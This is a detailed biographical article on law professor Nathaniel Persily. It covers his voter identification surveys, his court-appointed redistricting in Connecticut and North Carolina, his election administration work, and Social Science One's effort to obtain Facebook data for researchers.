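# Nathaniel Persily: from election law to the governance of platforms and AI

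## Education, academic posts and early scholarship

Nathaniel Persily is an American law professor and political scientist who holds the James B. McClatchy chair at Stanford Law School. He became known for his work in election law, writing on political parties, the census, campaign finance and voting rights. Courts in several states have appointed him to help draw voting districts. Since the late 2010s he has also worked on social media and, more recently, on artificial intelligence. His current Stanford Law School biography, *Nathaniel Persily*, divides his work into two areas, the law of democracy and the governance of technology. In autumn 2026 he taught courses in both.

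The law of democracy governs voting rights, parties, campaign finance, redistricting and the running of elections. Redistricting means redrawing electoral districts, which states usually do after the census every ten years. If a state fails to produce a lawful map, a court may have to supply one and may appoint a special master, an outside expert who carries out a task for the court and reports back. Election administration covers voter registration, polling places, voting machines, ballots and counting.

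Persily is a co-author of *The Law of Democracy*, a casebook (a law school textbook built around edited court decisions) that covers this whole field. He wrote the fifth edition, published in 2016, with Samuel Issacharoff, Pamela Karlan and Richard Pildes. It is the only edition on his 2022 list of publications, which goes back to 1995, so he seems to have joined the book with that edition. Franita Tolson joined the four for the sixth edition. Stanford's biographies date the sixth to 2020, which looks too early, since Persily was still listing the fifth in April 2022. His Stanford page also offers videos to go with the book, on subjects including the "white primary" cases, about Southern parties that kept Black voters out of their nominating contests, and the one person, one vote rule, which requires districts to have roughly equal populations.

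### Career

Persily took a BA and an MA in political science at Yale in 1992 and spent the following year at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He earned a second master's degree at Berkeley in 1994 and a doctorate in political science there in 2002, with a thesis called *When Political Parties Go to Court*. While working on the doctorate, he took a law degree in 1998 at Stanford, where he was president of the *Stanford Law Review*. His later posts are listed below, mostly with the dates given in his curriculum vitae of 11 April 2022 (Persily, 2022).

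| Dates | Post |
| --- | --- |
| 1998–1999 | Law clerk to Judge David Tatel, federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| 1999–2001 | Associate counsel, Brennan Center for Justice, New York University |
| 2001–2007 | University of Pennsylvania Law School: assistant professor, then professor from 2005 |
| 2007–2013 | Columbia Law School: professor, with the Charles Keller Beekman chair from 2008 |
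| 2013 to present | Stanford Law School: James B. McClatchy Professor of Law |
| June 2013–January 2014 | Senior research director, Presidential Commission on Election Administration |
| From 2017 | Co-director, Project on Democracy and the Internet, Stanford (current in April 2022) |
| April 2018–July 2020 | Co-chair, Social Science One, a project on access to Facebook data |
| From 2019 | Senior fellow, Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, Stanford |
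| 2019 to some time after April 2022 | Co-director, Stanford Cyber Policy Center |
| From 2020 | Co-director, Stanford-MIT Healthy Elections Project (current in April 2022) |
| From late 2025 or early 2026 | Co-director, Stanford Law AI Initiative |

He also taught as a visitor at New York University, Stanford and Harvard between 2004 and 2007, and spent 2012–13 as a fellow at Princeton. He has held Guggenheim and Andrew Carnegie fellowships, and he joined the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in 2019. He ranked sixth in Brian Leiter's count of the most-cited election law professors for 2016 to 2020.

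Two of the dates in the table need explaining because Stanford's pages conflict. Knight-Hennessy Scholars' *Nathaniel Persily*, a page of the university's graduate scholarship program, still lists him as co-director of the Cyber Policy Center. Stanford University's *Nathaniel Persily*, on the communication department's site, prints two biographies, the first with the AI Initiative and the second with the Cyber Policy Center. The second is clearly older, because it cites the 2016 casebook and refers to help for the 2020 election in the past tense, so it is poor evidence of what he does now. The curriculum vitae dates the start of the Cyber Policy Center post to 2019 and shows him still in it in April 2022. The law school's current biography omits the post, so he had probably left it by the time the school wrote that text.

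The AI Initiative is much newer. According to Law360's *Stanford Law School Names Executive Director Of AI Initiative*, it was introduced after the launch of liftlab, a Stanford lab that builds and tests AI tools for legal services. Stanford Law School's *Stanford Law Unveils liftlab, a Groundbreaking AI Initiative* (2025) dates that launch to 15 September 2025. By late February 2026 the school had named Irene Liu as the Initiative's executive director, working under Persily and his colleague Julian Nyarko, so the Initiative began between those dates.

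### Early scholarship

Persily's first articles, in 1997 and 1998, were about the origins of direct democracy in the American West and bail in international extradition cases. He then turned to political parties, the subject of his thesis. In 2000, he and Bruce Cain, one of his doctoral supervisors, published a reassessment of the legal status of political parties. A defense of party autonomy followed in 2001. He also wrote about race and the 2000 census, and in 2002 he argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that judges should tolerate district maps that protect sitting politicians.

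In a second line of work, Persily used opinion surveys to test what judges assume about the public. In 2004 he and Kelli Lammie published a study of campaign finance law, where the Supreme Court had allowed limits on donations partly because large gifts create an *appearance* of corruption. He later designed the Constitutional Attitudes Survey, a national poll run in 2009 and 2010, according to the Long Now Foundation's *Nathaniel Persily*. The best example of the method is a study of voter identification.

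### Voter identification and belief in fraud

In the 2000s some American states began to require photo identification at the polls to prevent voter impersonation, in which someone votes under another registered voter's name. Prosecutions for impersonation are rare, but defenders of the laws argue that successful impersonation goes unnoticed. Opponents, for their part, have trouble counting the eligible voters the laws keep away. Because both numbers are so hard to measure, part of the legal argument moved to public opinion.

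The Supreme Court had lent support to that argument in *Purcell v. Gonzalez* (2006), where it wrote that fraud "drives honest citizens out of the democratic process" and that voters who fear it will feel disenfranchised. Indiana used the argument to defend its photo ID law in *Crawford v. Marion County Election Board*. The state argued that it had a compelling interest in restoring confidence whether or not anyone could document actual fraud, and several briefs drew the parallel with the appearance of corruption.

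In *Vote Fraud in the Eye of the Beholder* (2008), Stephen Ansolabehere, then a political scientist at MIT, and Persily treated this as a claim about behavior that a survey could test. If the claim is true, people who think fraud is common should vote less than others, and people who face stricter ID rules should think fraud is less common.

The polling firm YouGovPolimetrix ran the surveys online, with samples that it matched to the adult population:

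- **2006:** a 36,500-person election study asked voters whether they had to show picture identification.
- **November 2007:** 2,000 people, half of them from the 2006 study, said how often they thought noncitizens voted or people voted twice ("voter fraud"), and how often someone stole or tampered with votes ("vote theft").
- **February 2008:** another 1,000 people answered a question about impersonation, the offense at issue in *Crawford*.

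Because people exaggerate their own voting, the firm also matched the 2007 respondents to official voter rolls. Seventy percent of them said they had voted in 2006, when actual turnout was about 40%.

Belief in voter fraud was widespread in 2007, when 26% of respondents called it very common and another 36% thought it happened occasionally. Wording affected the answers. When the 2008 survey described the same acts without calling them "vote fraud", the share in the top category fell to between 12% and 14%. On impersonation, 53% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats thought it happened very or somewhat often. People who believed in one kind of cheating tended to believe in the others. The correlation between belief in voter fraud and belief in impersonation was 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. This suggests a general distrust of elections more than a judgment about any particular crime.

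The first prediction failed. These are the 2007 figures, by how common people thought voter fraud was:

| Belief about voter fraud | Said they voted in 2006 | Voted in 2006, per official records | Definitely intended to vote in the 2008 primary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very common | 77% | 45% | 80% |
| Occasional | 69% | 44% | 74% |
| Infrequent | 70% | 43% | 66% |
| Almost never | 76% | 42% | 81% |
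| Not sure | 56% | 28% | 52% |

Recorded turnout barely changes from row to row, except among people who had no opinion about fraud. If the Court's theory were right, turnout would be lowest in the top row. Ansolabehere and Persily also doubted the theory's logic, because a voter who stays home is certain to have no influence, and fear of fraud might just as easily lead people to vote to counteract it.

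The data did not support the second prediction either. Showing identification in 2006 had essentially no correlation (−0.01) with belief in voter fraud a year later. The share of people who thought impersonation happened very often was 10% in the four states with the strictest rules, 8% in the seven most lenient states and 9% nationally.

These data have several limitations. The samples were too small for reliable estimates of opinion in single states. About half of voters said a poll worker had asked them for photo ID, although only Florida, Georgia and Indiana required it of everyone. Many had probably shown a driver's license where other documents would have been accepted. Respondents may also have been thinking of the whole country rather than their own state when they answered.

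Cause and effect are harder still to establish. Ansolabehere and Persily conceded that states might adopt ID laws where fear of fraud is already high, but they maintained that even this would contradict the idea that the laws calm such fears. That seems too strong, because if a law brought an unusually fearful state down to the national average, a later survey would find the same flat pattern that they found. Ruling this out would take measurements in the same states before and after the law. They also did not try to estimate how much fraud occurs or how many eligible voters ID rules exclude, which they considered the questions courts should be deciding.

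The Supreme Court upheld Indiana's photo ID law in 2008 anyway. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that public confidence in elections has independent significance because it encourages people to take part. *Questioning Questions in the Law of Democracy* (Zhang, 2022) recounts how photo ID laws then spread across the country. Missouri's highest court had rejected the same argument in 2006, calling perceptions "malleable" and warning that officials could shape a public misperception and then use it to justify burdens on the right to vote.

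The essay was disputed in *Frank v. Walker*, a challenge to Wisconsin's ID law. The trial court struck the law down after crediting an expert who relied on the study. A panel of the federal appeals court reversed, dismissing the essay on the grounds that it reported a single opinion poll and had not appeared in a refereed journal. The panel was right about the journal, but the essay drew on more than one survey. Judge Richard Posner, dissenting with four colleagues, used the findings to argue against the panel that if strict laws do not change how much fraud people perceive, they will not raise confidence either.

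Partly in response to that exchange, Persily, Ansolabehere and the MIT political scientist Charles Stewart III repeated the analysis in 2016 in *Revisiting Public Opinion on Voter Identification and Voter Fraud*, with newer surveys and many more states under ID laws. They again found that people in states with such laws were no more confident in elections and perceived no less voter impersonation than people elsewhere. Strong majorities still favored the laws, but the gap between the parties had widened, mostly because Democratic support had fallen. The gap was widest among people who followed the news closely.

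Stewart and colleagues took this as evidence that courts misunderstood how opinion forms. The judges assumed that voters feel reassured when they see a safeguard at work. Research on public opinion suggests that people mostly judge a policy by what their party's leaders say about it, and that beliefs about fraud follow broader feelings about government and those running it. The article also allows for a simpler explanation. Many respondents did not know whether their state required photo ID, and people can hardly be reassured by a law they have not noticed.

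Later evidence mostly supports the two studies. An explainer by the MIT Election Data and Science Lab reports no correlation between strict ID laws and higher confidence. The strongest influence on voters' confidence is whether their candidate won. The explainer is an exhibit to *Declaration of Matthew Gordon* (Gordon 2022), submitted in a Montana voting case. But another exhibit, an expert report by the political scientist Barry Burden, cites research suggesting that a strict law may raise confidence among Republicans and lower it among Democrats. *Strict voter ID laws make Republican voters more confident about elections*, a London School of Economics blog article based on a 2014 survey, also reports higher confidence among Republicans, but finds no link between strict laws and perceptions of fraud. Opposite shifts in the two parties would largely cancel out in a national average, so the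 laws may have affected confidence in ways that an overall comparison between states would miss.

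## Drawing districts for courts and improving how elections are run

Several courts have appointed Persily to draw electoral districts. His first such job came in 2002, when New York's legislature deadlocked over its congressional districts and a federal court named a former judge, Frederick Lacey, as special master. Lacey's staff called Heather Gerken, then a law professor at Harvard, and she recommended Persily, who had run a redistricting exercise for her class the year before. Persily was an assistant professor at the time. In the interview *Drawing for the courts*, he told the mathematicians Moon Duchin and Olivia Walch that it helped that he had no record in the field and no reputation for favoring either party. He also said that he had never registered with a party or given money to a candidate.

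Besides his work in Connecticut and North Carolina, Persily has drawn or helped draw district maps for courts in Maryland (2002), Georgia (2004), New York again (2012) and Pennsylvania (2018). The New Hampshire Supreme Court announced in *Theresa Norelli & a. v. Secretary of State* (2022) that it intended to appoint him as well.

### How a court comes to draw a map

Courts take up redistricting only when asked, usually through a lawsuit over a missing or unlawful map. In most lawsuits a judge can strike down a law and stop there, but an election cannot go ahead without districts, so the court may have to draw them. Dozens of courts had done so by the time Persily published *When Judges Carve Democracies* (2005), a primer for judges in this position. Those courts had little case law to guide them and used very different methods.

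Courts generally draw a map only as a last resort, after giving the legislature a second chance, which leaves them less time to draw their own. Persily advised judges to have a map in place a month before candidates begin to qualify for the primary ballot. To allow a month for drawing and another for hearings and changes, the court has to start about three months before qualifying begins. An expert can draft a statewide plan in about a week, he wrote, but a plan drawn that quickly may not be a good one. Legislators can keep negotiating while the court works.

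The judges also have to decide who will draw the map. Appointing a special master gives them some distance from it. If they hire an expert and direct the work themselves, they save time and money but have to answer for the result. They can also invite the parties to submit maps and pick one, although a court that chooses between a Democratic and a Republican proposal is bound to look partisan.

In *Upham v. Seamon* (1982), the US Supreme Court told federal courts to alter a state's plan only as far as needed to cure its legal defects. Courts have therefore usually adopted least-change plans, which keep as much of the old map as they can while fixing the violation. Persily pointed out that the old lines may reflect a lawful but self-serving bargain, which a court preserves when it defers to them. He warned that a plan protecting all incumbents equally would reduce competition and entrench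 the partisan bias of the old map. His aim was to set out the costs of each approach, and he did not conclude that courts should stop deferring. In some cases small changes are impossible anyway, for example when a state gains or loses several seats.

A court can forbid its mapmaker to see election results or incumbents' addresses. This protects against accusations of bias, but the map will still help one side. Compact districts that follow county lines, for instance, favor the party whose voters are spread more evenly across the state. Lacking this data can also make it harder to apply the Voting Rights Act, the federal law against diluting minority votes. In Persily's hypothetical, Black voters might have an equal chance of electing their preferred candidate in a district that is 50% Black if no incumbent is running. They might need 60% against a white incumbent, but only 40% with a Black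 incumbent. A mapmaker who doesn't know who holds the seat will tend to be cautious and set the percentage too high.

Public hearings can teach an outside mapmaker how people define their own communities, but they also attract politicians who present their own interests as a community's. Persily recommended deciding in advance which kinds of objection could change the map, because moving any line to satisfy one group gives another a reason to complain. The process went well in Lowell, Massachusetts, where he drew local districts after the settlement of a voting rights dispute. He took proposals from residents and then held hearings in English, Spanish and Khmer.

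Courts usually ask for districts that are compact, form a single connected area and respect county and town boundaries. These aims conflict, and each can be measured in several ways. There is no neutral way to decide whether it is worse to split one county five ways or two counties in half. Persily gave Duchin and Walch two examples from his own maps. In Georgia, he drew an almost perfectly square district, then found that a mountain range ran down the middle and people had to leave the district to get from one side to the other. In Maryland, following the boundary between Baltimore City and Baltimore County divided an Orthodox Jewish community that lived on both sides.

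### Connecticut, 2021–22

If Connecticut's bipartisan Reapportionment Commission cannot agree on a map of the state's five congressional districts, the state constitution gives the job to the Connecticut Supreme Court but sets no criteria for the judges to use. The commission failed to agree after both the 2010 and 2020 censuses. After the 2010 census, the court appointed Persily and adopted his plan in February 2012.

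The lines predated his plan, and the commission had negotiated them in 2001, when the state lost one of its six seats and two incumbents, a Democrat and a Republican, ended up in the same district. The compromise gave the map an odd shape that people call the "lobster claw". Republicans won three of the five seats in 2002, but Democrats have won all five at every election since 2008.

The parties' disagreement in 2021 was partly about Torrington, a Republican-leaning city that the map split between the 1st and 5th districts. The commission missed its November 30 deadline. According to a case summary by the American Redistricting Project, the court gave it until December 21 but required it to name three possible special masters by December 15. The parties could not agree on the names, and the Republicans submitted three of their own. The commission also missed the December 21 deadline.

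On December 23 the Connecticut Supreme Court appointed Persily as special master. Its *Order Appointing and Directing Special Master* (2021) left him little freedom. He could change the existing districts "only to the extent reasonably required" to equalize their populations, keep each one in a single piece and comply with federal law. He could not consider party registration, election returns or where incumbents lived. The new districts could not be substantially less compact than the old ones or split substantially more towns.

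The Republican commissioners objected to Persily's appointment on Christmas Eve, asking for two special masters, one from each party, and arguing that he would be partial to his own earlier work. Graziano (2021), in *Connecticut court rejects GOP challenge of special redistricting official*, reported the court's reply four days later. The justices said the complaint about how they had chosen him "borders on frivolous", that politics played no part, and that his knowledge of the districts should be helpful.

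#### Why 71,736 people had to move

The census counted 3,605,944 people in Connecticut. Equal districts would have 721,189 people each, except for one with 721,188. The filing *Response of the Reapportionment Commission Democratic Members to Redistricting Plan* gives the population figures needed to calculate how far each old district was from its target. The table assigns the smaller target to the 2nd district, the only choice that matches the published totals.

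| District | Population under the old lines | Change needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 717,654 | +3,535 |
| 2nd | 699,901 | +21,287 |
| 3rd | 715,360 | +5,829 |
| 4th | 746,816 | −25,627 |
| 5th | 726,213 | −5,024 |

The districts with too many people had a combined surplus of 30,651. Moving that many people would have been enough if the 4th District, in the southwest, bordered the 2nd, in the east. Because it does not, most of the 4th's surplus had to pass through the districts between them, and each step moved a different group of people into a new district.

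Persily changed the lines in only four towns, all of which the old map already split. Giroux, in *Connecticut U.S. House Map Favoring Democrats OK'd by Top Court*, gives the total and the number for Torrington, and the other three numbers follow by arithmetic:

- **Shelton:** 25,627 people moved from the 4th district to the 3rd, which removed the whole surplus of the 4th.
- **Middletown:** 19,798 people moved from the 3rd to the 1st, since the 3rd needed to keep only 5,829 of its new arrivals.
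- **Torrington:** 5,024 people moved from the 5th to the 1st.
- **Glastonbury:** 21,287 people moved from the 1st to the 2nd.

These add up to 71,736, or about 2% of the state's population. No smaller total is possible if the lines move only inside towns that were already split. Shelton was the only such town on the edge of the 4th district, and Glastonbury the only one on the edge of the 2nd, so the numbers for those two towns were fixed. Moving the line in Waterbury, the fifth split town, could also have taken people out of the 5th district, but it would have put them in the 3rd, which already had more people than it needed.

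Persily's report, quoted in The Day's *Special master recommends tweaks to Connecticut congressional map*, describes this as the minimum number needed for equal population. That is true only with the condition about split towns. The 2nd and 3rd districts also border each other, and moving people directly between them could have cut the total to about 52,000. This would have meant moving or splitting a town that the old map kept whole, or dividing Middletown among three districts. Persily's choice was a sensible reading of the order, but "least change" can mean moving the fewest people or disturbing the fewest towns. That April, the New Hampshire Supreme Court asked the parties in its own case how it should measure least change.

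The Democratic commissioners had proposed a plan that also moved 71,736 people. This is weak evidence of favoritism, because anyone who adjusts only the split towns and moves as few people as possible will get the same number. The Republican commissioners' plan, which put all of Torrington in the 5th district, moved 124,981. The Democrats showed that putting the whole city in the 1st instead would move 87,175. Two maps from the state Republican Party would each have moved about half a million people.

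#### The objection to least change

Persily submitted his report on January 18, 2022, with a recommended plan and an alternative. By then the Republicans were mainly objecting to the court's least-change rule. In a filing quoted by Giroux, they argued that it "necessarily advances the interests of the party favored by the current map", which Persily had drawn a decade earlier.

Their lawyer, Proloy Das, developed the point at a January 27 hearing, which Connecticut Public covered in *Court shows no interest in remaking CT congressional map*. He said courts owe deference to the commission's map when someone challenges it, but this time the commission had not produced one. He also argued that the rule discourages compromise, because the party that benefits from the existing map has no reason to negotiate if a deadlock always leads to minimal changes. The Republican members of the Connecticut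 Reapportionment Commission (2012) had predicted the same effect from Persily's first plan. The second deadlock is consistent with that prediction, but the commission had also deadlocked in 2011, before there was any court-drawn map to fall back on.

Aaron Bayer, for the Democrats, replied that both parties had agreed to the original lines and that the Republican candidate for governor had carried the 2nd and 5th districts in 2018. He argued that the constitution did not require judges to redo the political process. New Hampshire's court had given a stronger reason for the same approach in 2002, when it held that only a fully enacted plan has the political legitimacy to merit a court's deference. A judge who starts again must choose among principles that help different parties, without a mandate from voters. Das's point about incentives still holds, because it concerns how the parties will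 behave before the next case reaches a judge.

The justices asked no questions. On February 10 the Connecticut Supreme Court adopted the recommended plan in a short unsigned opinion, *In re Petition of Reapportionment Commission Ex Rel* (2022), and approved Persily's bill of $89,800. The court found that the plan "complies in every respect" with the December order, but it did not defend the order's instructions. Persily could not have corrected a Democratic advantage without disobeying them, and the ban on election data kept him from even measuring one. The court was responsible for preserving the old political balance, since it had chosen the kind of deference whose drawbacks Persily described in 2005.

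### North Carolina, 2017–18

In North Carolina, the legislature had drawn a map and a federal court doubted that it was lawful. The court had earlier found that several state legislative districts from 2011 were racial gerrymanders, meaning that race had been the main factor in drawing them without sufficient legal reason. The legislature drew replacements in 2017. The voters who had brought the case, *Covington v. North Carolina*, objected to 12 of the new districts, and the court thought that nine of the objections might have merit. Boughton (2017), in *Federal court appoints master to decide if districts remain unconstitutional*, lists the nine:

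| Chamber | Districts | Counties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Senate | 21 and 28 | Hoke; Guilford |
| House | 21 | Sampson and Wayne |
| House | 36, 37, 40 and 41 | Wake |
| House | 57 | Guilford |
| House | 105 | Mecklenburg |

The court appointed Persily on November 1 and gave him until December 1, according to his *Covington Special Masters Plan and Report* (2017). He sent the parties a draft on November 13 and asked for comments. As in Connecticut, he could not look at election returns, but he let the parties suggest changes to protect incumbents. *Special Master in Racial Gerrymandering Case Releases First Round*, from Greater Diversity News, reports that he would accept these changes only if they did not weaken the remedy. The voting rights group Democracy NC quoted him describing the final plans as "a limited response", although changing these districts also meant changing some neighboring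 ones.

The Republican legislators in charge of redistricting attacked both the map and the process. In a statement reproduced by the blog Lady Liberty 1885 in *Special Master Persily Produces Plan, Maps for NC Redistricting* (2017), David Lewis and Ralph Hise said that Persily had made many changes the Democrats wanted and called the proceedings "a thinly-veiled political operation". They made a more substantial legal argument in the *Legislative Defendants' Response to Special Master's Recommended Plan and Report*, which maintained that a court may not draw new districts, or have someone else draw them, until it has found something wrong with the existing ones. The judges had appointed Persily while they were still deciding. Their timetable resembled the one in his primer, which urges courts to start early but assumes that the state has already failed to produce a lawful plan.

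Some of his drafting choices also drew criticism. Opponents compared the jagged outline of one district around Greensboro to a buzzsaw. Persily told Duchin and Walch that the outline followed the town's irregular boundary. He also recalled a dispute over whether he had used the wrong boundary files for the state's cities, and said he had been "burned" by the experience.

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina ruled for the challengers in January 2018. Its *Covington Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2018) notes that Persily had revised his draft in response to the parties' objections. An amended order, *Covington et al v. The State of North Carolina et al* (2018), adopted the legislature's 2017 plans with his changes.

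That June the US Supreme Court upheld part of the decision and reversed the rest. It kept the court-ordered versions of Senate districts 21 and 28 and House districts 21 and 57, because the lower court had found that the legislature's replacements still sorted voters by race. It restored the legislature's House districts in Wake and Mecklenburg counties. The lower court had rejected those under the state constitution's ban on mid-decade redistricting, but the Supreme Court held that a federal court's role ended once it had cured the racial gerrymanders. The reversal therefore concerned the judges' choice of which districts Persily should redraw rather than the quality of his lines.

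### Improving how elections are run

New district lines also create work for the people who run elections. Persily's 2004 plan for Georgia paid close attention to county and city boundaries but ignored precincts, the small areas that officials use to assign voters to polling places. Officials had to redraw hundreds of them. He told Duchin and Walch that people consistently underestimate this work. Connecticut's court had tried to anticipate it by requiring someone from the secretary of the state's office to attend the public hearing and answer questions about precincts.

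Persily worked for the Presidential Commission on Election Administration, which President Barack Obama created in 2013 after some voters had stood in line for hours at the 2012 election. Its chairs, Robert Bauer and Benjamin Ginsberg, had been the leading lawyers for the opposing presidential campaigns of Obama and Mitt Romney. As senior research director, Persily conducted research and wrote the commission's report, *The American Voting Experience*, according to the curriculum vitae that the New Hampshire Supreme Court attached to its order.

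The report's best-known recommendation is that, as a general rule, nobody should have to wait more than 30 minutes to vote. This was a target for officials rather than a legal right for voters, because the commission could only advise the states and local governments that run American elections. Lines form when voters arrive faster than the check-in desks and voting booths can handle them, so officials can estimate how many of each they need from the expected turnout and the time each voter takes. The commission promoted online calculators to help with this. It also recommended online voter registration, more opportunities to vote before Election Day and quicker approval of new voting machines, because many existing ones were wearing out.

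During the pandemic in 2020, election officials had to handle far more mail ballots and keep polling places safe, often with fewer poll workers. Persily and Charles Stewart III, his co-author on the later voter identification study, led the Stanford-MIT Healthy Elections Project, which brought researchers and students together to help officials. Persily also taught a policy practicum at Stanford in which students worked on practical problems of running elections.

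## Studying social media and seeking access to platform data

In *Can Democracy Survive the Internet?* (2017), an essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, Persily asked what the 2016 presidential campaign had revealed about online politics. Barack Obama's campaigns had encouraged the belief that digital tools draw citizens into public life. Persily concluded from Donald Trump's victory that the same tools also helped demagogues, hoaxers and foreign governments. He saw the internet as only part of the cause, because political parties and the established news media had already lost much of their power, and social media platforms had taken over their role without having been designed for it.

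Persily worried most about virality, the rapid spread of a message from user to user, because it favors whatever provokes outrage. Anonymity protects whistleblowers and dissidents, but it also hides harassers and the people who run bots (automated accounts). Because the internet crosses borders, foreign governments can secretly take part in an election campaign, as Russia did in 2016. He also thought personalized search results and news feeds shelter people from information that might change their minds.

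He was less sure how much this had affected the result. The news site BuzzFeed had found that the 20 most popular false election stories drew 8.7 million shares, reactions and comments on Facebook, more than the top 20 stories from major news outlets. But the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow calculated that a single fake article would have needed the persuasive power of 36 television ads to change the outcome. About 8% of people in their survey said they had seen and believed fake headlines from the campaign, and nearly as many said the same of headlines the economists had made up.

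Persily replied that false stories can do harm without persuading anyone, by burying real information or making voters too cynical to vote. He had no direct evidence for the second effect, and his own 2008 study had found that people who thought fraud was common voted about as often as everyone else. Better evidence would have to come from the platforms, which had records of what each user saw.

Much of his later work was about getting access to such records. He and the political scientist Joshua Tucker edited *Social Media and Democracy* (2020), a survey of the research that ends with a chapter on the obstacles to studying platforms. He also co-directed the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, which the law school and the Freeman Spogli Institute run jointly. The Center studies technology, government and public policy, including online disinformation and platform regulation.

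### Social Science One

Persily and Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, designed Social Science One in 2018 to get Facebook to share more data with academics. The timing was awkward because the Cambridge Analytica scandal had broken days earlier. An academic had collected data about Facebook users and sold it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, in breach of his agreement with Facebook.

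In *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (King and Persily, 2019), they argued that companies will not give the same researcher both full access to data and freedom to publish. Consultants get the access and outside academics keep the freedom. Their solution was to divide these between two groups:

- **A commission of senior academics.** Its core members signed confidentiality agreements and could ask about any relevant Facebook data, system or policy. In return they gave up the right to publish from what they learned.
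- **Outside researchers.** They applied to use particular datasets and could publish without Facebook's approval.

The commission decided which questions the data could answer and invited proposals. Academic reviewers assessed the proposals, and ethicists examined the ones that passed. The commission made the final choice because only its members knew which subjects were off limits, for instance due to a confidential lawsuit.

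Eight foundations paid for the research: Arnold, the Children's Investment Fund, Democracy Fund, Hewlett, Knight, Charles Koch, Omidyar and Sloan. They pooled their money so that no foundation was the sole funder of any study, and they had no formal role in approving grants.

Facebook supplied the data and the staff to prepare it. The company could not pick the researchers, but it agreed to the general topic, helped appoint the first co-chairs and could stop a project that threatened users' privacy, its own legal position or its trade secrets. Facebook also described the research as "entirely prospective", meaning it would concern upcoming elections. The research was therefore not set up to investigate the 2016 election, although the controversy over that election had led to it, and its main dataset begins on January 1, 2017.

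### Twenty months of delay

King and Persily expected to have the data ready in about two months. By spring 2019 they had approved more than 60 researchers, who still had nothing like the promised dataset. That September, Social Science One announced a reduced version with about 32 million web links and 17 values for each. It recorded how often people had shared each link publicly.

In December, in a statement published by Social Science One, the two co-chairs and eight European advisers called the situation "untenable" and the reduced dataset "extremely limited in scientific value". They also wrote that the foundations had begun to withdraw because Facebook had not delivered. Social Science One and Facebook had put this more gently in an August statement, thanking the foundations for their support over a "planned one year term".

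Facebook released the full dataset in February 2020. It covered 38 million links that people had publicly shared more than 100 times by July 2019 and held more than 10 trillion numbers, or about 260,000 per link. Much of this detail came from breaking down views, clicks, shares and reactions by users' country, age, gender and political leaning. In *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research on social media's impact on democracy* (Nayak, 2020), Facebook's Chaya Nayak announced that 60 researchers at 30 universities would have access. Later versions grew to more than 40 trillion numbers.

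In *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* (King and Persily, 2020), the founders attributed most of the delay to Facebook's increasingly cautious view of privacy law. The company sometimes maintained that European data protection law and its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) barred researchers from analyzing data on individuals, even with names removed. King and Persily disagreed, but they acknowledged that Facebook had paid a $5 billion fine after Cambridge Analytica and that they themselves would not have to pay if they were wrong.

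### How differential privacy protected users and limited the findings

The founders had thought it would be enough to group the data by link, vet the researchers and audit their work. After more than a year of talks, they accepted differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to data so that nobody can work out what a particular person did.

In the standard definition of differential privacy, any given output must be almost equally likely whether or not the data include a particular person. The two probabilities may differ by a factor of at most *e*^ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy and more noise.

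Suppose the noise typically moves each count up or down by 15. A link with 20,000 clicks might appear to have 20,015, which hardly matters, but a link with 20 clicks in a small group might appear to have 35 or 5. The method therefore hides small groups as well as individuals, and King and Persily conceded that this could make some legitimate research questions impossible to answer.

Noise can also bias results for large groups. Suppose a researcher uses the number of times people saw a link to predict how often they shared it. In a simple regression, random noise in the number of views shrinks the estimated relationship to

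*V* / (*V* + *N*)

of its true size, where *V* is the variance (a measure of spread) of the true view counts and *N* is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, the relationship will look half as strong as it is. *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, a paper on the Facebook dataset, warns that noise can also exaggerate effects or reverse their direction, and offers methods for correcting the bias. King and Persily said that with these corrections, using the data would usually be like having a large sample instead of the whole population. Researchers could correct for the noise because they knew how Facebook had added it.

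### The missing half of American users

In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the data it had given researchers left out American users with no detectable political leaning, about half of its users in the country. No correction for noise could have fixed this mistake. The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*, reported that at least 110 researchers had received the data. King said dozens of papers relied on it. Persily called the error "a friggin' outrage" and a breach of Facebook's promises.

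Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, found the anomaly. He was one of the advisers who signed the 2019 protest asking for independent auditors to check the platforms' data. Under King and Persily's model, the commission was supposed to vouch for the data, but the error lasted about a year and a half.

Its effect varied from study to study. Jennifer Allen and three colleagues had estimated how many clicks on Facebook went to fake news, and they repeated the analysis in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (Allen, Mobius, Rothschild and colleagues, 2022):

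| Data for December 2018 | Share of clicks going to fake news |
| --- | --- |
| Facebook dataset with the error | 10% |
| Facebook dataset after correction | 7% |
| Representative sample from the research firm Nielsen | 2.5% |

The error had made Facebook look worse than it was. But most of the gap remained after the correction, because the dataset included only links with at least 100 public shares. Fake news is more likely than other content to be shared publicly once someone has seen it, so the cutoff overrepresented it. The cutoff, which Facebook and Social Science One had disclosed from the start, distorted this study's result more than the error did.

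### Depending on a company's goodwill

Some scholars had objected to the arrangement before the error came to light. Philip Howard of Oxford told Times Higher Education that taking part was not worth the effort under the terms. He saw no reason for a project that had already passed a public funder's scientific and ethical reviews to need Social Science One's approval too. Researchers also had to work on Facebook's systems instead of their own.

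After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook and Twitter restricted their application programming interfaces (APIs), through which outside software requests data. The media scholar Axel Bruns described this in *After the 'APIcalypse'* (2019) as part of a fight against critical research, and in a keynote talk (2026) he called the scandal a "convenient excuse". King and Persily took Facebook's legal fears more seriously. The fine partly supports their view, but in their own 2019 protest they pointed out that Facebook still approved businesses to use its APIs, so privacy law cannot have ruled out all sharing.

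The founders' main defense was that no company would accept a partnership without some control over the subject. Public agencies and foundations also limit the topics they fund. The founders stressed that Facebook had kept its promise not to choose researchers or approve findings. That promise protected researchers who already had data, but it gave them no way to make Facebook hand over more. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), a paper on research with scarce platform data, borrows the phrase "independence by permission" from a study of later research collaborations by Meta, Facebook's parent company. The phrase also fits Social Science One.

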